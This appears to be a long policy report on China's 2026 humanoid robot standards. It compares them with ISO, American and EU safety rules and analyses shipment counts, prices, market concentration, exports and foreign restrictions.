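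The ban on inducing dependence is the hardest clause to test. It could be read as a rule about how the robot behaves. A tester could say goodbye and see whether the robot pleads, makes the user feel guilty or offers a reward for staying. This is practical, although a maker that knew the scripts could train the robot to pass them. The clause could also be read as a rule about the robot's effect on users. To test that, researchers would have to follow people with and without the robot for months, and the result might still be unclear. A widower who talks to a robot every evening may be doing so to avoid his friends, or because he has none left. The first reading would work as a requirement for market entry, and researchers could study users once the product is in use.

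Some clauses may also conflict with the other eight standards. Fast deletion protects a patient's privacy, but the standard on data recording is likely to require robots to keep evidence for accident investigations. If a robot injures a patient in March and the family complains in June, investigators will need a recording that may already have been deleted under a strict rule. The drafters could let robots keep records of joint forces, commands and software versions for a long time and delete images and voices sooner, except after an accident. That would require the groups working on ethics, personal data and data recording to set their time limits together.

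## How the Chinese rules compare with international, European and American ones

No country seems to have a binding standard in force specifically for humanoids. Outside China, makers rely on general machinery law and voluntary safety standards for industrial and service robots. Some of these standards already apply to humanoids, but the one that deals most directly with falls is still a draft.

### ISO's draft for robots that have to balance

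The draft, ISO 25785-1, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or wheels. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* reports that the working group deliberately avoided the word "humanoid".

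A humanoid on a stable wheeled base falls outside this definition. ISO has a separate working draft, ISO 26058-1, for industrial mobile robots that don't have to balance. A Chinese company that makes both kinds may therefore need to meet two ISO standards, even though the June deployment programme treats them as one kind of product. ISO's division makes sense for safety, because cutting the power makes a balancing robot fall but not one on a stable base.

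The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would cover a humanoid carrying parts through a factory but not one carrying water to a patient. It also excludes robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control, although these can fall in the same way. ISO plans a second part on how to integrate balancing robots into a workplace.

By June 2026, ISO had circulated the committee draft for consultation. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, which takes part in the working group. The standard would be ready around mid-2028 on that timetable. Robot Today expected it in 2026 or 2027, which now looks too early.

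Some humanoids may start working outside safety fences before then. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects this within 18 months, or by about April 2028, and considers the safety standards far from ready.

### Standards for factory and service robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published a much longer version in January 2025, and Robot Today describes its most important change as a move from "collaborative robots" to "collaborative applications". A robot that can safely hand someone a sponge may be dangerous when it hands over a knife, so safety depends on the task and the workplace as well as the machine. This suits humanoids, which are meant to do many tasks. But the standard was designed for arms fixed in place and doesn't address the danger of a robot falling over.

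The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, was released on 29 October 2025 and is 403 pages long, according to The Robot Report. Its first two parts adopt ISO 10218, and the third covers the use of robot cells, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The new edition also includes guidance on cybersecurity and on people and robots working together (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

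The industry association behind it, A3, gives more specific advice on balance in its technical report TR R15.108, which explains how to analyse the hazards of legged and balancing robots. Robot Today describes the report as a bridge until ISO 25785-1 is ready. In September 2026, A3 completed a separate safety series for industrial mobile robots with a standard on what users must do in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

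These American documents are voluntary, but an inspector or a court may use them to judge whether an employer took reasonable care. An American measure of July 2026 blocks new foreign-made humanoids from the market for national security reasons (Le Fil Robotique, *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage*, 2026), but it sets no standard for falls or collisions.

ISO 13482 is the closest match for the robot on the hospital ward. The 2014 version covers personal care robots. The revision covers service robots in homes and businesses and deals with physical contact between robots and people, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The revision had reached the final approval phase by June 2026, four years after the start date given in *Robotics*, from the German standards body DIN.

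The standard excludes medical applications. A robot that brings water is probably a service robot even in a hospital, but one that helps a patient exercise after surgery may not be. Robot Today also points out that the standard, which covers public settings, was not designed for walking on two legs. ISO's draft on balance excludes public settings, so a two-legged robot on a hospital ward could lack suitable balance requirements under either document. Another working draft, described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots and might narrow this gap.

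### IEEE's list of missing standards

IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, published a report on humanoids in September 2025. The report is the foreign document most similar to China's February framework, because it identifies standards that still need to be written or extended. IEEE (2025) concentrates on classification, stability, and interaction between people and robots. It treats stability as the critical bottleneck, where performance measures and safety tests are most urgently needed.

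China's framework is much broader than IEEE's, with separate parts for data, components and applications. IEEE gives more prominence to falls than the Chinese plans do, even counting the mandatory standards proposed in December.

In an article on the IEEE report, Mike Oitzman of The Robot Report expected the safety standards to take another two to three years and thought the wait would probably reduce the pressure to rush humanoids to market. That pressure hasn't eased in China, where makers already ship tens of thousands of humanoids.

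### What European law requires, and when

A humanoid sold in the EU almost certainly counts as a machine under EU law, so it must already meet the binding requirements of the Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace that directive on 20 January 2027, a date confirmed by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The regulation will apply equally to a Chinese humanoid that a European hospital imports.

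The EU Machinery Regulation's general requirements include keeping machines stable enough not to overturn, but they give no method for testing a walking robot. Its security requirements are more specific. Connected machines need protection against accidental or malicious corruption and must record changes to their software, according to *Machinery Regulation*, a guide by the consultancy Conformance.

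The EU's AI Act was supposed to add requirements for high-risk AI in machines, on subjects such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. The EU changed this in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which exempts machinery from their direct application. The European Commission must instead write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the relevant articles.

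Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection for up to two years. Their example is a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that keeps no record that could explain the failure. A humanoid that fails to recognise a patient would raise the same problem.

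The omnibus's exemption for machinery explains little of the gap, because the AI Act's requirements for products had not started to apply. They were due in August 2027, and the omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for other regulated products too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The more serious risk for machinery is that the Commission will be late in transferring the requirements or will weaken them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the change as a reorganisation of duties, but the final text as decisive.

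The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that detects patients and slows the robot down would qualify, but software that plans how to fetch a cup might count as automation, even though a bad plan could spill hot tea on someone. A model that does both jobs should probably count, but the maker's description of its purpose will matter a great deal.

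### The comparison on five points

| Rules | Binding? | Falls and balance | Cybersecurity | Performance levels | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standards of October and November 2026 | No | Walking test, no published requirement on falls | No published requirement | Yes | Maker or buyer; no official scheme reported |
| Chinese proposals of December 2026 | Yes, once in force | Perhaps | Planned | Unclear | Undecided |
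| ISO 10218:2025 and its American version | No | Not for balancing robots | Yes | None for tasks | Maker and installer |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | No | Yes, in industrial workplaces | Unclear | Unclear | Undecided |
| ISO 13482 | No | Not designed for walking robots | Unclear | None for tasks | Maker or outside laboratory |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | General duty | Yes | None for tasks | Usually the maker |
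| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machines | Yes, by 2 August 2028 | Not directly | Yes | Accuracy, without a fixed figure | Depends on the final text |

The difference between binding and voluntary is less sharp than the table suggests. In the EU, a product that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Its maker may comply in another way, but then has to prove it. DIN lists a project to turn ISO 25785-1 into a European standard, so the voluntary ISO text could become the easiest way to satisfy binding European law. Chinese regulators similarly give voluntary standards force by citing them. Europe also has trouble producing standards on time. By October 2026, only one of the planned European standards for the AI Act had been published, on quality management.

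Europe will have the earliest binding cybersecurity rule in the table. From January, the Machinery Regulation should give European authorities grounds to act against weaknesses like the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots. China's proposed cryptography standard is unlikely to be ready before mid-2028. Researchers also give cybersecurity less attention than physical safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

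Robot Today argues that cybersecurity is the best starting point for mutual recognition, because makers could use IEC 62443, the international standards for industrial security, everywhere. That is plausible for methods such as risk assessment, but agreeing on encryption would be harder if China required its own algorithms.

China differs most in setting performance levels. Its October standards specify, for example, how often a robot must succeed at grasping an object. The foreign safety standards aim to prevent injury and let buyers decide how well a robot must work. A robot that meets ISO's safety rules may therefore still be useless for a task such as fetching water, and China's grasping minimum doesn't ensure that a robot won't fall on a patient.

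Compliance is also checked differently. ISO doesn't certify products. Under the American and international standards for industrial robots, whoever installs the robot must assess the risks of the particular task. In the EU, makers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories require an outside body, according to a European Parliament summary. One category is safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This would probably include a patient detector that keeps learning on the ward, but it's less clear whether it would include one that stops changing after its maker trains it.

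China's February framework does not certify robots, and certifiers are not allowed to use the November grading standard because it is a sector standard. Robot Today is therefore wrong to describe the Chinese system as one that certifies a robot's intelligence. It has a point about the grade, which a robot keeps wherever it works, whereas a risk assessment describes a robot in a particular place. China's planned standards for substations and appliance factories will bring its system closer to risk assessment.

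### Is China first, or alone?

Robot Today calls the February framework the world's first national standard system dedicated to humanoids and embodied AI. This may well be true of government plans, since IEEE's earlier report came from a professional association and covered less ground. The article goes too far when it adds that China is the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids and has "leapfrogged" ISO's work on balance. The framework is a plan that sets no requirements, while ISO's draft does set them.

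Safety rules that apply to humanoids also exist outside China. ISO published its standard for personal care robots 12 years before the February framework, and European machinery law is already binding. But these rules fit humanoids imperfectly. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the American standards organisation ASTM, argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability, emotional influence and users without training. China has proposed a mandatory standard on emotional influence. If the drafters can make it testable, it may have a stronger claim to be the first of its kind than the framework does.

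The claim to be first is also better founded for decision and planning, where the drafters said in Beijing Daily that no comparable foreign standard existed. This fits what is known of ISO 10218, which does not cover how developers train a robot's AI. But the drafters' statement applies to only one part of a five-part series, and not to safety. Other countries may also have preferred to wait until the technology settled, rather than having tried to write such a standard and fallen behind.

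### Are Chinese standards becoming international ones?

China is active in international standards for AI. According to a 25 November headline on Qianlong, a Beijing news site, it has led work on 29 general international AI standards and coordinated 49 for particular industries. The figures don't show how many of these concern humanoids or embodied AI, or how they are divided between ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

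China led the work on IEC 63310, a standard published in 2025 that sets performance criteria for robots that assist older people in connected homes. It shows that a Chinese-led group can take a robot standard through the international process. But it isn't specific to humanoids and predates all of China's 2026 humanoid standards, so it isn't evidence that those standards are spreading abroad.

Leading an international project also doesn't necessarily mean that a country's domestic standard will be adopted. The leader organises the work and often supplies the first draft, but experts from other countries can change the draft and national members vote on the result. Better evidence that Chinese standards were gaining acceptance abroad would be an international draft that used China's grading levels or its definition of a humanoid, or a foreign regulator that accepted a Chinese test report.

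ISO's work on balance offers little evidence of Chinese influence so far. Robot Today names Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and A3, all American, as the working group's leaders. Chinese experts may well take part too. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* puts attendance at the group's Barcelona meeting at 40 to 50 people but doesn't list them. But the group chose to define its robots by how they balance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Yicai that China's definition of a humanoid is an important contribution to international standards.

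China gets more leverage from its market share than from its definitions. Yicai puts China's share of global humanoid shipments at 97% in the first half of 2026. If nearly all robots use Chinese data formats or the same hand connection, foreign suppliers have a practical reason to adopt those standards whether or not ISO does. Market share gives China less leverage over safety, because European authorities can require even the largest producer to meet European law.

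It is also too early to expect much influence abroad, since the first Chinese humanoid standards are barely two months old, while ISO allowed three years for its draft on balance. Chinese standards are most likely to spread in subjects that have no established foreign standard, such as planning and the grading of intelligence. On falls, ISO may well influence China instead. Chinese drafters will be working on the mandatory mechanical standard at the same time as ISO's group, and could save much effort by adopting its tests and extending them to hospitals and homes.

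## Effects on the industry and on competition so far

The new standards have had very little time to change the industry. The first national standards take effect in April 2027, and TC08's five sector standards came out only in November 2026. Nearly everything that happened to Chinese humanoid makers in 2026, including their fast growth, therefore has other causes. That growth is also hard to measure. Published shipment counts differ by a factor of two, and one revenue figure in the Chinese press is about a hundred times too high.

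### Makers, models and shipments

MIIT reported more than 140 makers and over 330 models in January 2026, according to an article on the website of the World Internet Conference. On 20 July it reported more than 400 Chinese models, over half of the world total, according to Xinhua. Neither article defines what counts as a separate model, so a robot offered with two types of hand might count as one model or two.

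The figure of more than 40,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 comes instead from a report by an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, according to Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The same report puts China's share of world shipments at 97%. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) notes that the report does not disclose its counting method.

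Market research firms give much lower numbers, even though theirs cover the whole world. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Smart Analytics Global put the total at about 19,100, according to *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (China Daily, 2026). The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a second Chinese industry group, claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

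| Who counted | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Area covered | Share of Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of 100 | More than 40,000 | China | 97% |
| Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | China | Not reported |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World | 95% |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World | At least 86% |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | World | More than 97% |

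The highest count is hard to reconcile with the estimates for individual companies. Counterpoint estimates that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids and Unitree just over 7,000, which is more than the other two firms estimate. If China shipped 40,000, its remaining makers must have shipped about 23,000, four times what Counterpoint found for all other makers in the world. Galbot, in third place, shipped only about 1,100. In December, Counterpoint put worldwide shipments for the first nine months of the year at just over 38,000, still below 40,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

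Market research firms also make mistakes. Omdia, another such firm, estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200 humanoids in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), but Unitree's listing prospectus gives 5,511. The prospectus also shows one reason counts differ, since the company built 5,716 robots that year but booked sales of only 5,215. But an error of about 1,300 robots can't explain a gap of 15,000 or more. The Committee of 100 may have used a wider definition, such as one that includes simple educational robots. A worldwide total between 19,000 and 25,000 is the better estimate.

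China's dominance is much less uncertain. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that China "shipped" 77.9% of the total, but this is probably the share that Chinese customers bought. Koetsier, also using IDC's data, gives about 78% for Chinese customers and 95% for Chinese makers.

The lower counts also make TC08's identity platform look more complete than it did against a figure of 40,000. IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Adding the first half of 2026 brings the total to about 43,000, and the 28,000 robots on the platform equal roughly two thirds of that total.

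### Revenue and prices

The largest error is in Yicai's August editorial, which cites MIIT data to put the revenue of China's larger humanoid companies at more than 300 billion yuan in 2025 and 165.5 billion in the first half of 2026. Xinhua reports the same two MIIT figures for China's whole robotics industry, which includes factory arms and vacuum cleaners.

Xinhua's version must be right. It converts 300 billion yuan to about $44.7 billion, while IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue in 2025 at about $440 million. AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, had revenue of 1.05 billion yuan that year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that Smart Analytics Global expects only about $1.6 billion worldwide even for 2026.

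It is unclear whether prices have fallen. Koetsier reports that the average price of a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But IDC's figures for the whole of 2025 work out to about $24,400 per robot, and compared with that, Koetsier's latest average is an increase.

The average price depends heavily on which robots people buy. In 2025, UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services, or roughly 760,000 yuan (more than $100,000) per robot. If customers buy more small robots for shows and classrooms, the average falls even when no model has become cheaper. Determining whether humanoids are getting cheaper would require tracking the price of the same model, or of models with the same abilities. The new grading standard could eventually help with this.

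### Cheaper parts

TC08's secretary-general, Liang Liang, expects standards to lower the cost of fitting parts together and shift research money from repeated basic work to core technology, according to Robotics and Automation News.

Some parts have already become much cheaper, but for reasons other than the new standards. Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, reports that harmonic reducers from the Chinese company Green Harmonic cost 30% to 50% less than those of its Japanese rivals. Zhang published this comparison in March 2026, two weeks after the February framework and more than a year before the revised reducer standards take effect. Zhang points to the electric car industry as a reason for the lower prices, since its suppliers of motors, power electronics and precision parts also serve robot makers.

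Production experience could explain a further fall. Suppose, for illustration, that costs drop by 20% each time the total number of humanoids ever built doubles. IDC's figures suggest that this total slightly more than doubled, from about 21,000 at the end of 2025 to about 46,000 by mid-2026. At that rate, costs would have fallen by about 22% in six months without any standards.

A better test would compare how the prices of different parts change over the next few years. Joints and dexterous hands have had TC08 standards since November, while touch sensors have none from the committee. If joints and hands get cheaper much faster than touch sensors, standards may be part of the reason. If the prices of all three fall at the same rate, larger orders and better production are the more likely causes. Common interfaces can't remove every bottleneck. Zhang notes that China still depends on Japanese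 and European machine tools to make the most precise components.

### Test results that buyers can compare

Common tests would help buyers choose among more than 400 models, but there is no evidence yet that buyers use them. This is partly because most of the national test methods don't exist yet, and partly because of who the buyers are.

The test results matter most to factories and warehouses, which took 13% and 5% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count, about 4,000 robots in total. They also matter for some service robots that have to handle objects, such as those Galbot supplies to unstaffed pharmacies. More than 60% of the humanoids went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Reliable dancing matters more to a theme park, and ease of programming to a laboratory, than whether a robot grasps rigid objects 90% of the time.

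TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) cites a Smart Analytics Global estimate that is very different, with industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The word "commercial" probably explains the difference. Manufacturing, logistics and customer service make up only 37% in Counterpoint's data, so Smart Analytics Global must have counted many other robots as commercial, perhaps including ones that perform in shopping centres.

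### Fewer and larger makers

Chinese officials worried about overcrowding before the framework came out. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid robot companies and warned that very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research. The commission promised to develop rules for companies entering and leaving the market.

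Yicai's editorial argues that unified standards will lower costs and push weaker companies out of the market faster. Weaker companies could be pushed out because test results expose bad robots, or because the cost of testing is hardest on small firms. But standards could also help new companies enter, since a start-up that can buy standard joints and hands doesn't have to develop its own.

There were few signs of a shake-out in the first half of 2026. Yicai counts 116,000 new companies in the humanoid field in those six months, although this must include many that don't build robots. Investors also kept funding newcomers. Of the 182 Chinese embodied AI companies that raised money in the first quarter, 45 were less than a year old, according to EqualOcean's *2026 中国具身智能企业出海全景报告* (2026), a report on Chinese robot companies' expansion abroad.

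Sales are already concentrated. According to Counterpoint, the five largest makers, all Chinese, accounted for 86% of world shipments over six months. Even if China's roughly 135 other makers had shipped all of the remaining 3,000 or so robots, they would have averaged only about 23 each. Many of these companies are unlikely to survive on sales alone.

This concentration predates the framework. The top three makers already had about 80% of the market in 2025, according to Omdia. More recently, concentration has fallen, as AgiBot's share dropped from 43% in the first half of 2026 to 28.8% in the third quarter and UBTECH rose to third place, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. AgiBot's quarterly shipments hardly fell, but its competitors' shipments grew. Neither change has an obvious connection to standards.

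The number of makers the market can support also depends on its growth, which is hard to forecast. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted more than 510,000 shipments a year by 2030. By September, IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000.

Standards may not solve the problem of similar products. EqualOcean observes that companies with the same suppliers, manufacturing skills and technical approach soon end up competing on price. Common parts could make this worse. They would help if makers used the savings to develop better software or robots for particular jobs, as Liang hopes, but makers might instead cut prices further.

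### Factories, subsidies and state orders

Standards could bring humanoids into factories faster by giving robot makers and their customers a common basis for contracts.

The number of factory robots grew in the first half of 2026, but the leading projects began without the new standards. Galbot announced successful tests on the battery maker CATL's production lines in March, and AgiBot placed groups of robots on lines for electronics and car parts through partnerships with two manufacturers. UBTECH raised the year's planned shipments of its factory model from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000 months before the first national standards came out. Counterpoint found that parks, shops and other public venues, not factories, accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

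State support is a more obvious influence. EqualOcean lists a 100-billion-yuan government investment fund in Beijing, which probably also covers other technologies, and a 1-billion-yuan fund for embodied AI in Shanghai. Local governments pay for training and testing sites, according to Zhang. The state is also a customer. IDC found that laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres together took about 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Many schools, universities and data centres are public bodies, but it is unclear how many of these buyers were.

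The effects of subsidies, state orders and standards will be hard to separate, because the same officials often control all three. The June deployment programme, for instance, promotes TC08's identity scheme and also rewards successful regions. If robots that follow the scheme sell well, the reason could be buyers' trust or state support for the projects that use them. The clearest evidence that the standards themselves influence buyers would come from private companies that ask for compliance without receiving a subsidy.

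### Exports

Even if foreign regulators don't recognise Chinese test reports, cheap Chinese robots could spread Chinese interfaces. Zhang expects this mainly in developing economies, where affordable automation would bring in Chinese technology and standards. A Vietnamese factory with 50 Chinese robots, for example, would have good reason to buy hands and software that fit them.

IDC's figures imply that Chinese makers exported between 4,250 and 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, roughly a fifth of their shipments. The exact number depends on how many of the few non-Chinese robots went to customers in China. These exports took place before any foreign buyer could have asked for compliance with the October standards.

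Competition at home may be a stronger reason to export. Of the 182 companies in EqualOcean's sample, 73 were already active abroad and 21 were preparing to be. EqualOcean attributes this partly to crowding and price competition in China. The sample covers all kinds of embodied AI, and fewer than a fifth of its robot makers build humanoids, so the share of humanoid makers expanding abroad could be different. Exports could rise because the domestic market is too crowded, whether or not anyone abroad accepts Chinese standards.

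### Who gains from the standards

Supporters see standards as infrastructure that every company can use. Yicai complains that each maker now has to repeat existing development work for each new product. The best evidence for this view is that many makers build only a few dozen robots a year and can't afford to develop their own joints, hands and data tools.

The main objection is that the leading companies are writing rules for their competitors. AgiBot and Unitree, whose founders are vice-chairs of TC08, together had about 74% of world shipments by Counterpoint's count. Few industries give two companies with such a large market share such a prominent role in writing standards.

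Even a technically neutral rule can favour large companies, because they can spread the cost of testing over more robots. If testing a model for compliance cost 1 million yuan, AgiBot would pay about 100 yuan per robot if it spread this over 9,700 robots. A maker with 23 robots would pay more than 43,000 yuan per robot, over a fifth of the average price of a humanoid. Real costs may be much lower, and AgiBot would have several models to test, but the difference would remain large.

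There is less evidence that the leaders have already used their position unfairly. The published minimum values are low, so they probably exclude few serious competitors. AgiBot and Unitree are rivals, and each has reason to oppose an interface that copies the other's product. Stronger evidence of unfairness would emerge if the committee's detailed rules on plugs, message formats and data match one company's existing products.

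Foreign companies have a stronger complaint, because none has a seat on the committee. The effect on makers of complete robots is small for now, since non-Chinese companies account for about 5% of the world market. The effect on suppliers may be larger. Zhang points out that Chinese robot companies depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training and simulation, and Japanese companies still sell harmonic reducers in China. A standard for simulation platforms or joints could favor a Chinese competitor over these suppliers.

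A supplier usually has more influence on a first draft than on one its competitors have already agreed on. This weakens the defence that foreign firms still have other ways to take part, as Siemens did in SC42.

### Restrictions abroad

Foreign governments have so far responded more to where humanoids are made than to how well they meet any standard. The United States has gone furthest, with the July 2026 measure that keeps new foreign-made humanoids off its market. In September 2025, the Commerce Department had already opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which could lead to tariffs. American lawmakers have proposed bills to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoids.

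A leaked draft of the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act would have added robotics in general to the strategic sectors in which the EU wants more products "made in Europe", according to a newspaper report that Zhang cites. If enacted, such a preference would make it harder for Chinese makers to win public contracts in Europe, their most popular destination abroad in EqualOcean's sample.

A Chinese test report would do little to overcome any of these measures. A robot can pass every test for grasping and walking and still send data to a server that a foreign government distrusts. Better security standards might ease some of the concern if independent laboratories outside China could check the results, but the robots would still come from China.

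Zhang thinks closer scrutiny is justified where robots could have military uses, work in critical infrastructure or collect sensitive data. But Zhang warns that broad restrictions could leave Western companies building excellent prototypes while China produces the robots and sets the standards. Zhang proposes protecting the most sensitive areas while keeping common rules for basic safety, accident reports and low-risk connections between machines. Without common rules, companies may have to develop two versions of the same product.

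No foreign humanoid maker appears to have announced plans to meet the Chinese standards. Foreign makers have little reason to do so yet, because the standards are voluntary and Chinese customers buy almost entirely from Chinese companies. Tesla, which already makes cars in Shanghai, may be one of the first to have to decide whether to meet them if it chooses to sell its Optimus robot in China.

### What would show an effect

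There seem to be no public figures on how many tenders cite the new standards, how many robots have passed tests based on them, or how many brands share the same parts. These figures, along with part prices and exports, would be the best evidence of whether the standards have had an effect.

| Measure | Sign of a real effect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders | Buyers without subsidies require compliance and reject robots that fail | Officials may copy a standard's number into a tender and never check |
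| Certificates | Independent laboratories issue them, and some robots fail | If every robot passes, a certificate tells buyers little |
| Shared parts | Several brands use the same joint or hand without an adapter | Makers may share a supplier for other reasons |
| Part prices | Joints and hands get cheaper faster than parts without a standard | Orders may also have grown faster for joints and hands |
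| Exports | A foreign customer or regulator accepts a Chinese test report | The customer may care only about price |

For certificates, the October national standards are the ones to watch, since certifiers may not use sector standards.

It will be hard to tell what the standards changed unless someone records baseline figures before April 2027 for part prices, the time it takes to fit a robot with another company's hand, and the failure rates of robots in factories. Shipment counts may provide a simpler sign. If industry groups and research firms adopt the definition of a humanoid in MIIT's August draft, their totals should no longer differ by a factor of two.
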